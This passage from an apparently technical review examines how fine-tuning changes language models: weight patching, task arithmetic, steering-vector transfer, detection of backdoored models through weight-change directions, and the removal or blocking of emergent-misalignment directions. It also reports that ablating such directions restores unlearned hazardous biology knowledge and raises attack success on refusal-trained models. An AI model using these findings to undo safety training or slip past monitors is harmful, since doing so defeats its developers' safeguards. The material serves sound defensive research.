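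Testing neurons one at a time can still give the wrong ranking. Sun and colleagues found that knocking out a fairly small set of early neurons could make performance collapse suddenly, although no single neuron was responsible for the behaviour. Suppose a later component needs a total signal of at least 5 and six neurons each contribute 1. Knocking out any one neuron has no effect, but knocking out any two stops the behaviour. Restoring just one neuron in a model with none of the signal also has no effect. F may reflect such partial contributions, since a similarity can rise gradually, but the text does not show them.

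The important neurons also differ between tasks. When the researchers restored the 2,000 early neurons that mattered most for one instruction, this usually helped with that instruction more than with others. There seems to be a common arrangement of early neurons, middle heads and late neurons, but no single set of weights for following instructions in general.

Of the methods in this section, weight patching comes closest to identifying a cause, because it tests whether part of the weight change from training is enough to move the base model toward the tuned one. The result still depends on which two models are compared and how large the patched parts are. A cause made up of small changes across thousands of neurons would be hard to find by testing each neuron separately.

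### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

Sun and colleagues also used their scores to merge models that others had fine-tuned from Llama-2-13B for different purposes. For each component, they gave more weight to the model whose change scored higher. Merging a coding model and an instruction model this way gave an average of 37.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 34.1% for plain averaging. They regard this as further support for their localisation, but a method can be useful without having found where an ability is stored. The merged model scored 54.0% on IFEval, far above the 35.5% of the instruction model itself, so merging did more than preserve what that model had learned.

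*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already given a similar warning about factual knowledge. Researchers often use activation tests to find the layer that seems to store a fact, then edit the weights there and take a successful edit as confirmation. But the study found that these tests are a poor guide to which layer is best to edit. It also points out that a successful edit doesn't show whether stronger evidence for a location means a better edit, whether an edit at that location is necessary, or whether another location would work better.

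An edit can work without involving the weight that training changed. In the one-number MLP, for example, raising either of two weights doubles the output.

Weight patching avoids part of this problem because it copies the weights that training produced. A successful weight patch therefore shows that the change training made at a location is enough, whereas a successful edit shows only that some change there is enough. Knocking out the same components also gives some evidence about whether they are necessary. It is harder to tell whether other components would do better, because the comparison with activation patching covers only one alternative ranking.

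### Adding and subtracting whole weight changes

One can also treat the whole weight change as a direction in which to move a model. *Editing models with task arithmetic* introduced this idea and calls Δθ a task vector. Given base weights θ, the edited weights are

θ + λΔθ

With λ = 1, this gives the fine-tuned model. A negative λ moves the weights away from that model, and researchers can combine two tasks by adding their task vectors. The term "task vector" is confusing because some researchers, including Sun and colleagues, also use it for a direction in activation space.

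Task arithmetic is informative when it predicts the effect of a new combination of weight changes. These predictions are most reliable when the changes are small. Suppose a neuron's output is w_g × w_u, and one task raises w_g from 1 to 1.5 while another raises w_u from 1 to 1.5. Each change alone adds 0.5 to the output, but together they add 1.25 instead of 1.

In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) subtracted "tuning vectors" from medical language models and measured accuracy on ten medical tests. Tuning vectors are directions based on how fine-tuning changed the weights.

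| Medical model built on | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72.4% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.2% | 74.4% |
| Phi-3.5 | 79.3% | 78.9% |

The Llama model's accuracy may have dropped because the model stopped giving answers in the required form, not because it lost its medical knowledge. On CareQA, a multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 9.4%, which is lower than random guessing would give. Tanwar and colleagues also report that models without these vectors follow instructions poorly. In the Phi model, removing the vectors hardly affected accuracy, so they were not necessary for most of what these tests measure.

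Contrastive weight steering tries to isolate one trait by subtracting one fine-tuned model's weights from another's. Its developers generate one set of answers with a system prompt that asks a model for a trait, such as sycophancy, and another set with a prompt that asks for the opposite. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, without the system prompts, and use the difference between the copies' weights as the direction for the trait. If training changes one copy's weights by c + t and the other's by c − t, the difference is 2t. The effects of anything the two sets share, such as length or format, are part of c and cancel.

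The developers compared weight steering with persona vectors, which are steering vectors computed from differences in average activations. On sycophancy tests that differed from the training questions, weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not only its tone. When the developers tried to make a model "evil", activation steering carried over less well to direct answers on multiple-choice questions about ethical behaviour. When the model reasoned before answering, activation steering also produced more contradictions between the reasoning and the final answer.

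In another test, the developers trained a model never to refuse school-level maths problems, then tried to make it refuse harmful requests written in the style of such problems. Weight steering based on a narrow set of harmful questions achieved this, but activation steering based on the same questions did not. Ordinary training on a mixture of the two kinds of data also generalised surprisingly well.

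These results are consistent with input-dependent changes working better than constant ones, since a weight change adds ΔW(z − μ) as well as a constant. They don't prove it, because the two methods also derive the direction differently. The developers tested only one approach to activation steering, and a fitted vector might have done better than an averaged one.

The same weight directions can help predict behaviour. The developers measured the cosine between an "evil" direction and the weight changes from other training runs. With a few exceptions, the cosine distinguished training data that cause emergent misalignment from control data, without needing any prompt on which the model had misbehaved. A high cosine is only a warning sign. Contrastive weight steering can control behaviour and sometimes predict it, but it treats the weight change as a single object, so it doesn't show which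 part of the change causes the trait.

### Directions taken from the weight change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take directions directly from the weight change and then look for activations that line up with them. They begin with the singular value decomposition of each ΔW, which writes it as a sum of rank-one pieces:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Piece i moves the output along the direction uᵢ by σᵢ(vᵢᵀz), where z is the input. In every layer, the researchers take the 20 largest pieces from each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in attention and one in the MLP, which gives 40 directions uᵢ.

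To monitor a model, they run it on ordinary text and record the lowest and highest cosine between each direction and the activations. They then flag any input with a token outside these ranges and widen the ranges to include it. False alarms become rarer as the model processes more text. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the latest of n inputs has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. For t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million inputs the rate is at most about 0.26%.

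The main test used backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. In eight of the nine setups, the method flagged 93–100% of the responses to triggered prompts and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%, below the 93% minimum claimed in the paper's summary. The researchers attribute the lower rate to trigger words, including "OpenAI", that were also common in the ordinary text, and report much better results with other words.

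The method flagged 98.7–100% of triggered prompts on five backdoored models produced by reinforcement learning. Measuring only the size of the difference between two models' activations caught 11.5–97.4% at a 2% false alarm rate, so the direction of a change evidently matters here as well as its size.

Directions from the weights are especially helpful when triggered examples are rare. On one of these models, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The analysis separated triggered prompts from the others when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not with only 10. A single direction from the weight change separated them clearly, and finding it required no triggered prompts.

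A flagged activation doesn't show that the weight change caused the behaviour. The cosine compares the activation with uᵢ, the direction in which fine-tuning pushes, but the old weights may also push along uᵢ. To test the direction's effect, one can remove the activation's component along uᵢ and see whether the behaviour changes.

Zhong and Raghunathan removed selected directions from models that others had trained to "unlearn" certain knowledge. In one such model, this recovered 77% of the original performance on hazardous biology questions and 39% on cybersecurity questions. In another, which had learned to resist harmful requests, the success rate of attacks rose from 9.6% to 82.1%, though this attack also added a prefix to the prompt. The method worked less well on a model that had unlearned facts about Harry Potter than on the others. The biology result is good evidence that fine-tuning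 suppressed the knowledge through these directions, and stronger evidence than detection alone provides, because removing them brought much of the knowledge back.

The researchers also used the directions to audit three ordinary open-weight instruction-tuned models. They ran a million conversations through each model, found the conversations with the highest and lowest cosine for each direction, and had a language model summarise what these had in common. For Qwen2.5-7B, 26 of the summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

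The audit correctly predicted that Qwen would use the most emoji, but the number of directions didn't predict the order of the other two models. The audit also doesn't reliably show what was in the training data. Political content made up about 2–4% of a sample of OLMo's fine-tuning data, yet no summary of OLMo's directions mentioned politics. Since the summaries depend on the conversations that the analyst supplies, the audit can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them. The analyst gets the directions from the weights but still needs activations on suitable text to interpret them.

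### Training a model to describe its own weight change

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe a weight change in words, using a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning. In one experiment, they made 4,760 rank-1 LoRAs, each of which makes a model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt contains a secret code. They then trained one more LoRA, the interpreting adapter, so that a model with both this adapter and any one of the other LoRAs applied would correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

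The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of the LoRAs and tested it on the other 100. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its similarity to the true topic. For comparison, the researchers asked the model the same question without the adapter, and separately had another language model guess the topic from answers to 20 general questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, including tests in which the trigger was an invisible space instead of a code.

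| Trigger | With the adapter | Asking directly | Guessing from 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret code, as in training | 4.76 | 1.21 | 1.38 |
| Invisible space at the start | 4.66 | 1.19 | 1.69 |
| Invisible space at a random position | 4.58 | 1.23 | 2.31 |

The adapter therefore finds the hidden topic even when the type of trigger was absent from its training data. It also worked on higher-rank LoRAs and, to a lesser extent, on fully fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B.

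A second adapter learned to summarise news. Each LoRA had been trained on 100 stories about one event, and the adapter had to produce the headline, which the stories never stated in a single sentence. The adapter scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. Neither adapter worked on the other's task, with the topic adapter scoring 1.25 on news and the news adapter 1.22 on topics, about the same as the model without an adapter. Goel and colleagues think more varied training data might help.

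The method also failed to recover the triggers. The researchers trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, but the adapters got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. An analyst can thus use the method to learn what topic a model will talk about, but not which code triggers it. Goel and colleagues suggest that working backward from a trigger detector to the trigger may be harder than naming the behaviour the trigger sets off.

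Despite its name, the method may not interpret weights. The adapter never receives the weight change as an input, so the changed weights can influence the answer only through the activations they produce while the model processes the question and writes its reply. If part of the weight change doesn't affect those activations, the answer can't reflect it. The adapter may work by activating the hidden topic, much as the trigger would, and then getting the model to name it. Goel and colleagues leave open whether it works mainly on weights or on activations.

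Diff Interpretation Tuning therefore describes a weight change. Its descriptions can predict behaviour when the new model resembles those in the training set, but they don't identify the weights responsible and aren't guaranteed to be true.

One of the researchers has also described an earlier experiment informally, without giving figures. The team tried to replace the weight change with a soft prompt, a sequence of trained vectors that a model processes as if they were words. They trained it to make the original model behave like the fine-tuned one, and the two did behave very similarly. But when the team tried to interpret the soft prompt, it resembled neither the trigger nor the true difference between the models. A soft prompt is portable in the same way as a steering vector, but this one transferred the behaviour to the original model without revealing what training had changed.

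## Whether the representation works in other models

Using a representation in a different model is the strictest test of its portability. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually have similarly arranged activations, so researchers can move a vector between them unchanged. For other pairs of models, researchers first have to learn a map from one model's activations to the other's.

### Moving vectors within a model family

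The table gives the full results of the transfer experiment in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, in which Sinii and colleagues moved vectors trained with reinforcement learning between related models. The last three columns use the paper's scale, where 0 is the receiving model's score without vectors and 1 is its score with its own vectors. The raw scores are averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

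| Receiving model | Score without vectors | Score with its own vectors | Base model's vectors | Instruct model's vectors | Math model's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5% | 22.7% | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4% | 23.8% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3% | 34.1% | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 36.4% | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8% | 38.9% | 0.55 | 1.00 | −0.34 |
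| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3% | 42.8% | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9% | 9.2% | 1.00 | 0.28 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.3% | 21.8% | 0.74 | 1.00 | – |

Nearly all the transferred vectors help, though often much less than the receiving model's own vectors. Sinii and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning and other fine-tuning largely preserve the relevant directions.

The one negative result, −0.34, is a loss of only about one point, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gains just 3.1 points from its own vectors. The same Math vectors raise Qwen2.5-7B from 12.0% to 30.0%. The effect of a transfer therefore depends partly on how much the receiving model can still improve.

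In all three families, base vectors do better in the instruct model than instruct vectors do in the base model. One possible reason is that the base models have more to learn. Some of them score near zero, partly because they don't give answers in the required format. Vectors trained on these models have to correct the format, while vectors trained on an instruct model need not. Sinii and colleagues did not test this explanation.

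The scale also exaggerates the asymmetry between the two 1.5B models. Base vectors add 9.8 points to the instruct model and instruct vectors add 8.5 points to the base model, but the relative scores are 0.94 and 0.38 because the base model had twice as much to gain. At 7B, the order in points reverses, with instruct vectors adding 8.7 to the base model and base vectors adding only 1.7 to the instruct model.

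Transfer also depends on the prompt format. For the Llama results in the table, the instruct model received its questions in the base model's format. In another format, it scored 11.8% without vectors, 26.1% with its own vectors and 11.7% with the base model's vectors, so the transfer score fell from 0.74 to about zero. The base vectors may have been compensating for an unsuitable prompt, or they may work only with the format used to train them.

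### Why an unrelated model needs a map

The numbers in a vector have meaning only relative to the weights that read them. Suppose the later layers of a model compute Uh from an activation h. We can build a second model that stores Rh instead, where R is a rotation or reflection, and reads it with URᵀ. Since RᵀR is the identity matrix, URᵀ(Rh) = Uh, and the two models always give the same output. But adding the first model's steering vector v to the second model gives

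URᵀ(Rh + v) = U(h + Rᵀv)

This is equivalent to adding Rᵀv to the first model, not v. Reproducing the original effect requires adding Rv to the second model. For example, if R swaps two coordinates, (0, 6) has to become (6, 0). With 4,096 coordinates and a random rotation, the cosine between v and Rᵀv is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the unconverted vector works no better than a random one.

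Two models trained from different random starting weights have no reason to use the same coordinates, and they may also differ in width.

### Learning a map from shared text

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned maps between small and large models of the same family. They ran both models on the same internet text and jointly fitted two maps, one in each direction. Each map turns an activation h into Ph + c, where P is a matrix and c is a fixed vector. They minimised the squared distance between the mapped activation and the other model's activation for the same token. They also penalised any difference between an activation and the result of mapping it to the other model and back.

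To move a steering vector, one needs only the matrix, because c cancels:

[P(h + v) + c] − [Ph + c] = Pv

The map can contain millions of numbers and still meet the requirement that a portable representation have a simple rule, because Chen and colleagues fitted it on general text and can reuse it for any vector. A map fitted to raise a task score, however, could produce the gain itself.

Chen and colleagues tested the maps by running the early layers of one model, converting the activations, and finishing with the later layers of the other. Going from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B raised the prediction loss to 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the 9B model alone and 2.52 for the 2B model alone. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token fell from 9.4% in the 9B model to 3.8%. With the map from 9B to 2B, it fell less, from 8.0% in the 2B model to 6.5%. Linear maps therefore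 preserve a lot, but when Chen and colleagues describe the predictions as close to the originals, they are being generous about the map from 2B to 9B.

For steering, they computed the average difference between activations on English text and on text in another European language, then used it to make Gemma answer in that language. They mapped this direction from one Gemma model to the other but measured the appropriate strength again in the receiving model. The transferred vectors worked on average, but for individual languages they tended to work either about as well as the receiving model's own vectors or hardly at all. More common languages did better. Vectors for formatting instructions gave weaker results. A map's average error is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular vector will transfer.

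### Maps between families and maps from vocabulary

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) moved concepts between model families, starting from labelled features of a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B. Models from different families split text into different tokens, so the researchers compared whole passages, using the highest value each feature reached in a passage. They fitted several kinds of map on 500,000 passages, then steered the receiving models toward ten concepts.

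They measured how much the share of outputs expressing the concept rose at the best strength they tried, as a percentage of the largest possible rise. The table shows this percentage for two kinds of map and for random directions.

| Receiving model | Random direction | Linear regression | Rotation or reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one layer | 1.4 | 2.8 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, one layer | 1.6 | 2.5 | 24.6 |
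| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, several layers | 1.6 | 7.2 | 85.1 |

Steering Llama toward London, for example, changed its joke about a scarecrow into one about a Londoner taking a ladder to a party. Linear regression, which doesn't have to preserve lengths and angles, barely beat random directions on the first two models. Someone who tried only linear regression might have concluded that the concepts don't transfer.

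Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, made a map between models without comparing activations. Each model's output matrix has one row per token. Within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, the angles between these rows are similar across model sizes, so Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map from 100,000 of one model's rows to the corresponding rows of another.

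They used it to move vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, from the 1B and 3B Llama models to the 8B model. Each test question offered two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. In most cases, the transferred vectors changed the 8B model's choices much as its own vectors did. Vectors for reducing toxic language also transferred between most of the GPT-2 models.

Lee and colleagues' explanation is that a steering vector can raise the scores of tokens whose output rows it resembles, even when it is added at an earlier layer. For example, they moved a vector for preferring immediate rewards from the 8B model to the 3B model, where its closest tokens included "simpler" and "immediate". If this is right, the map should work best for vectors that promote particular words, and is less likely to work for vectors that act mainly by changing what the middle layers compute.

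### Transferring a concept and transferring a gain

All three studies transferred a concept, a language or a behavioural tendency, but none measured whether a transferred vector makes a model better at a task.

A concept vector succeeds if the receiving model represents the concept and expresses it when steered. A vector for French, for example, can succeed even if the French answers are wrong. Improving performance also requires the model to be capable of the behavior the vector triggers. A vector that makes a strong model check its calculations might make a weak model write that it is checking without finding any mistakes.

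Sinii and colleagues measured a gain, but only between models similar enough not to need a map. None of these studies tests whether a learned map can transfer a performance gain. One could test this by fitting a map between Qwen and Llama on ordinary text, using it to convert the reinforcement-learning vectors, and measuring Llama's accuracy on mathematics.

### Adding a weight change to another version of the model

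There is better evidence that weight changes can transfer performance gains between models. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of the Llama 3.0 8B base model from those of its instruct version and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. They then did the same from 3.1 to 3.0. This is task arithmetic, but the weight change is added to a different base model from the one it was computed from. The table shows how many points each weight change adds, and the two base models score within two points of each other on every test in it.

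| Test | 3.0 change in Llama 3.0 | 3.0 change in Llama 3.1 | 3.1 change in Llama 3.1 | 3.1 change in Llama 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.5 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| MATH | 11.5 | 10.6 | 31.0 | 27.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 9.2 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| MMLU | −1.8 | −1.7 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 42.1 | 46.9 | 44.1 | 42.1 |

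On the two mathematics tests, each weight change keeps about 90% of its effect in the other model. The small loss on MMLU from the 3.0 change also carries over. Lin and colleagues compare the results with each receiving model's own instruct version, which is useful for developers but reflects both how well the change transfers and how good the training was. By that standard, the 3.0 change recovers only 34% of the MATH gain in Llama 3.1, and the 3.1 change recovers 238% in Llama 3.0. Since each change has nearly the same effect in both models, this gap is probably due to the 3.1 instruct training being better for mathematics.

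The researchers tested when such transfers work using five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2 7B. The first three come from a long stage of training on web text, and the last two from a short stage on higher-quality and more technical text. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics data and added the resulting weight changes to the other checkpoints. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for two receiving checkpoints.

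| Source of the weight change | Added to the end of the web stage | Added to the end of the technical stage |
|---|---|---|
| No weight change | 24.4% | 65.5% |
| Web stage, 300,000 steps | 32.0% | 19.6% |
| Web stage, 600,000 steps | 39.8% | 17.3% |
| Web stage, end (929,000 steps) | 60.4% (own) | 70.3% |
| Technical stage, 6,000 steps | 22.6% | 77.1% |
| Technical stage, end (12,000 steps) | 24.0% | 75.5% (own) |

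The change from the nearest checkpoint improves the final model slightly more than its own fine-tuning does, while the changes from the two earliest checkpoints ruin it. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the models are close and linearly connected, meaning that moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other never makes the model much worse.

They also suggest that only stronger base models can use a transferred change. But the two strongest checkpoints are only 6,000 training steps apart, while the weaker ones are about 300,000 steps apart, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a model's strength from the effect of the distance between checkpoints.

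Transfer depends on direction here too. The change from the end of the web stage adds 4.8 points to the final model, but the final model's change doesn't improve the web-stage model. The final model's change may rely on abilities from the technical stage, just as vectors trained on an instruct model may rely on what instruction tuning supplied.

### Aligning the weights first

When two base models come from separate training runs, their neurons are in different orders. If W₁ and W₂ are the matrices before and after a layer's nonlinear function φ, then for any matrix P that reorders the neurons,

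W₂φ(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ)φ(PW₁x)

The reordered network computes the same function, but a weight change taken from the original network would alter the wrong neurons. One has to reorder the weight change as well, adding PΔW₁ to the first matrix and ΔW₂Pᵀ to the second.

In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) find a suitable ordering by comparing the weights of the two base models, without using any data. They match attention heads first and then the units within each pair of heads, so that units from different heads don't get mixed. They tested the method on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, using two versions pretrained on different datasets. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

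| Task | New base model | Weight change added directly | Weight change aligned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 49.02% | −7.62 | +4.95 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 45.97% | −22.00 | +3.64 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43.42% | −5.39 | +1.10 |
| Textures (DTD) | 47.50% | −0.15 | +0.21 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 55.00% | −8.29 | +6.50 |

Alignment turns every loss into a gain, so mismatched neurons were part of the problem. But the gains are small. On the first three tasks, the original model scored well above 95% after fine-tuning. If the new model could also reach 95%, the aligned weight changes would recover only about 2–11% of the available gain. Reordering fully corrects the mismatch only if every neuron in one model has an exact counterpart in the other, which is rare in separately trained networks.

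Activation maps might do better because they can combine coordinates as well as reorder them. Chen and colleagues suggest using their maps to move LoRAs between models but did not try it. For a weight change ΔW that reads from and writes to the residual stream, the converted change would be QΔWP, where P maps the receiving model's activations into the source model's activation space and Q maps the result back.

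### What follows from failure and success

A failed transfer doesn't refute an explanation of the original model. As the rotated model shows, a vector could produce the whole gain in one network and do nothing in another that computes the same function. In practice, a transfer can also fail because the researchers chose an unsuitable map or prompt format, or because the receiving model has little room to improve.

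A failed transfer is more informative if the second model improves with its own vectors and the same map successfully transfers other vectors to the same layer. That would give us reason to think the second model lacks the mechanism or uses it differently, but the explanation could still be correct for the first model.

A successful transfer is evidence that the two models share some structure, especially when random directions have little effect, as in the experiments of Puri and colleagues. But it doesn't show that fine-tuning improved either model through that vector. For example, there was no weight change for the base vectors that scored 0.94 in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to explain. Adding "To" to a prompt is an even clearer example, because we can try it in any English-language model without a map, and an improvement wouldn't tell us what fine-tuning did to the weights.

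Transferring a weight change successfully doesn't identify a vector either, because the change may act through both constant and input-dependent shifts. For a more specific test, researchers could fit a vector to the Llama 3.0 instruct model's outputs, then add the vector and the 3.0 weight change separately to the Llama 3.1 base model. If both additions corrected the same answers and caused the same new mistakes, the vector would be a good substitute for the weight change in both versions. If only the weight change helped, the vector would be missing something that the weight change transfers between versions.

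## Removing the representation and combining the tests

Steering and patching the base model test sufficiency. To test necessity, researchers remove the representation from the fine-tuned model and measure how much of the gain disappears:

lost share = (fine-tuned score − score after removal) / (fine-tuned score − base score)

A representation can recover the whole gain in the base model and still have a lost share near zero if the fine-tuned model has another way to get the same answers.

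### Removing a direction from a fine-tuned model

Much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, so the "gain" is again an increase in bad answers. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) extracted a direction from the average activations of a misaligned model. Removing this one direction neutralised the misbehaviour in models trained on quite different data, according to the account of that work in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026).

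Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute how general this is. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model separately on several datasets. The average cosine between the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice was 0.77, but between those from bad medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, a lost share of 71% if the original model never gives such answers. Instead removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.28%.

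The rise may occur because removing a direction sets the activation's component along it to zero, which is not necessarily neutral. For example, if the medical model's component along the insecure-code direction is normally −5, removal moves the activation 5 units toward insecure-code misalignment.

Removal sets the component to zero, which can also be the wrong value even if the direction is correct. If the component is 2 in the base model and 5 in the fine-tuned model, removal takes away both the 3 that fine-tuning added and the 2 that the base model was already using. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw this kind of damage in a small Qwen model trained on bad medical advice. Removing a direction lowered misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.3%, but the model then refused 65 of 800 questions. Its score for giving medical advice in the trained style also fell from 2.28 to 1.18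 out of 5.

Resetting the component to the base model's value avoids this problem. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) did this with attention heads. They trained three LoRAs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and, for each LoRA, found the five heads that pushed activations furthest along that LoRA's misalignment direction. While the fine-tuned model wrote its answers, they replaced these heads' outputs with the base model's. The table shows the percentage of answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

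| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Five selected heads reset | Random heads reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The last column shows the average over ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the selected set. In the medical model, resetting random heads produces about a third of the drop seen with the selected set. Coherence didn't fall, and the number of correct answers on 30 easy maths questions changed by at most one. Each rate comes from only nine prompts with 16 answers each, so the interval for the medical model's 16-point drop is wide, from about 6 to 27 points.

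### Blocking a direction during training

Removing a representation from a finished model shows whether the model now relies on it, but not whether training could have produced the improvement without it. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by removing chosen directions from the activations during training.

The method changes what training can put in the weights. Suppose a layer computes h = Wz, and the experimenter removes the unit direction r before later layers receive h. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to what those layers receive, the gradient for W is

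(I − rrᵀ)gzᵀ

With g = (3, 4) and z = (1, 2), the ordinary gradient gzᵀ has rows (3, 6) and (4, 8). If r = (0, 1), blocking the gradient along r changes the second row to (0, 0), so the loss gradient no longer changes how much W writes along r. If the gain still appears, training produced it another way; otherwise, the gain depended on this direction under this training procedure.

Blocking the representation during fine-tuning is therefore a more direct test of what the weights learn. But it produces a different model, and the ordinary fine-tuned model may still use the representation even if training could have produced the improvement without it.

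In the original experiments, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues summarise, a 32-billion-parameter coding model was trained to write insecure code. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Blocking certain directions during training reduced this to 0.5% or 2.4%, depending on how the researchers chose the directions. The model wrote vulnerable code in 39.9% of cases before training, 93.9% after ordinary training, and 84.8% or 87.3% after training with blocking. Blocking therefore preserved 83–88% of the intended increase in vulnerable code and removed 40–88% of the unintended misalignment.

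Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also compared removal and blocking using the same directions, which they took from the weight change of an ordinary LoRA. They added a third method that blocks part of the weight update itself. For each matrix, they find the largest rank-one piece uvᵀ of the ordinary LoRA's change. They then start again from the base model and subtract that piece from every gradient G:

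G − ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

Here ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩ is the amount of uvᵀ in G. If u = (0, 1) and v = (1, 0), the gradient in the example above becomes (3, 6) and (0, 8). Training can no longer change how the first input coordinate affects the output along u, but it can still change how the second does.

One of the two models in the table learned from bad medical advice. The second model learned from financial posts on Reddit, most of them right-leaning. The last column gives the probability that the second model answers questions on other political topics with a right-leaning view, which was 33.6% before fine-tuning.

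| Intervention | Misaligned answers, medical model | Adherence to the trained medical style (0–5) | Right-leaning answers, finance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.28 | 47.3% |
| Direction removed from the finished model | 0.3% | 1.18 | 41.6% |
| Direction removed during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 45.9% |
| Weight update blocked | 0.5% | 2.28 | 39.7% |

In the finance model, removing the direction after training eliminated 42% of the political drift, while removing it during training prevented only 10%. Part of the ordinary model's drift seems to depend on the direction, but training could produce most of the drift without it. The activation block was also incomplete, because it covered only the ten places where the direction best separated the two kinds of answer. The weight block covered every matrix the LoRA could change, which may be why it prevented more of the drift.

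The medical percentages are too small for fine comparisons, since 2.7% of about 800 answers is about 20. The blocked piece is also the largest part of the weight change, so blocking it might simply weaken the training. Blocking the second-largest piece would be a good control.

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) uses a causal test to choose which features to block. It starts with sparse-autoencoder features that differ between a base model and a misaligned one. It keeps a feature only if strengthening it makes the base model misbehave and weakening it repairs the misaligned model, or, for some features, if weakening causes the misbehavior and strengthening repairs it. Training then penalizes any movement of the selected features beyond their base values in the harmful direction.

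In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on incorrect financial advice produced misaligned answers to 40% of general questions. A strong penalty on 20 features at layer 20 reduced this to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were incoherent. Also freezing the layers after layer 20 reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% with little added incoherence. The model still learned to give bad financial advice. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because fine-tuning had changed them most, worked partially at best.

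### When training finds another route

These blocks don't always last. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs (passes through the data), misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the later layers, so it can return without those layers learning to work around the block.

They then ran the model in which misalignment had returned, but replaced its layer-20 activations with the base model's for each generated token, and the misalignment disappeared. The later layers could not produce it from the base model's activations, so the new mechanism had to act through layer 20. A second search at that layer found other features that could also control the behaviour, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower. Misalignment most likely returned because earlier layers had learned to send a similar signal along directions the penalty didn't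 cover.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found something similar in the insecure-code model when they blocked weight updates along directions taken from labelled answers. Misalignment rose from 0.6% after one epoch to 3.3% after two. When they took the directions from the weight change instead, misalignment was 0.0% after two epochs and after three. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, report more generally that training against a concept's direction can move the concept to another direction, erase it from the layer or leave it in a nonlinear form.

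### Behaviour that returns while the edit remains

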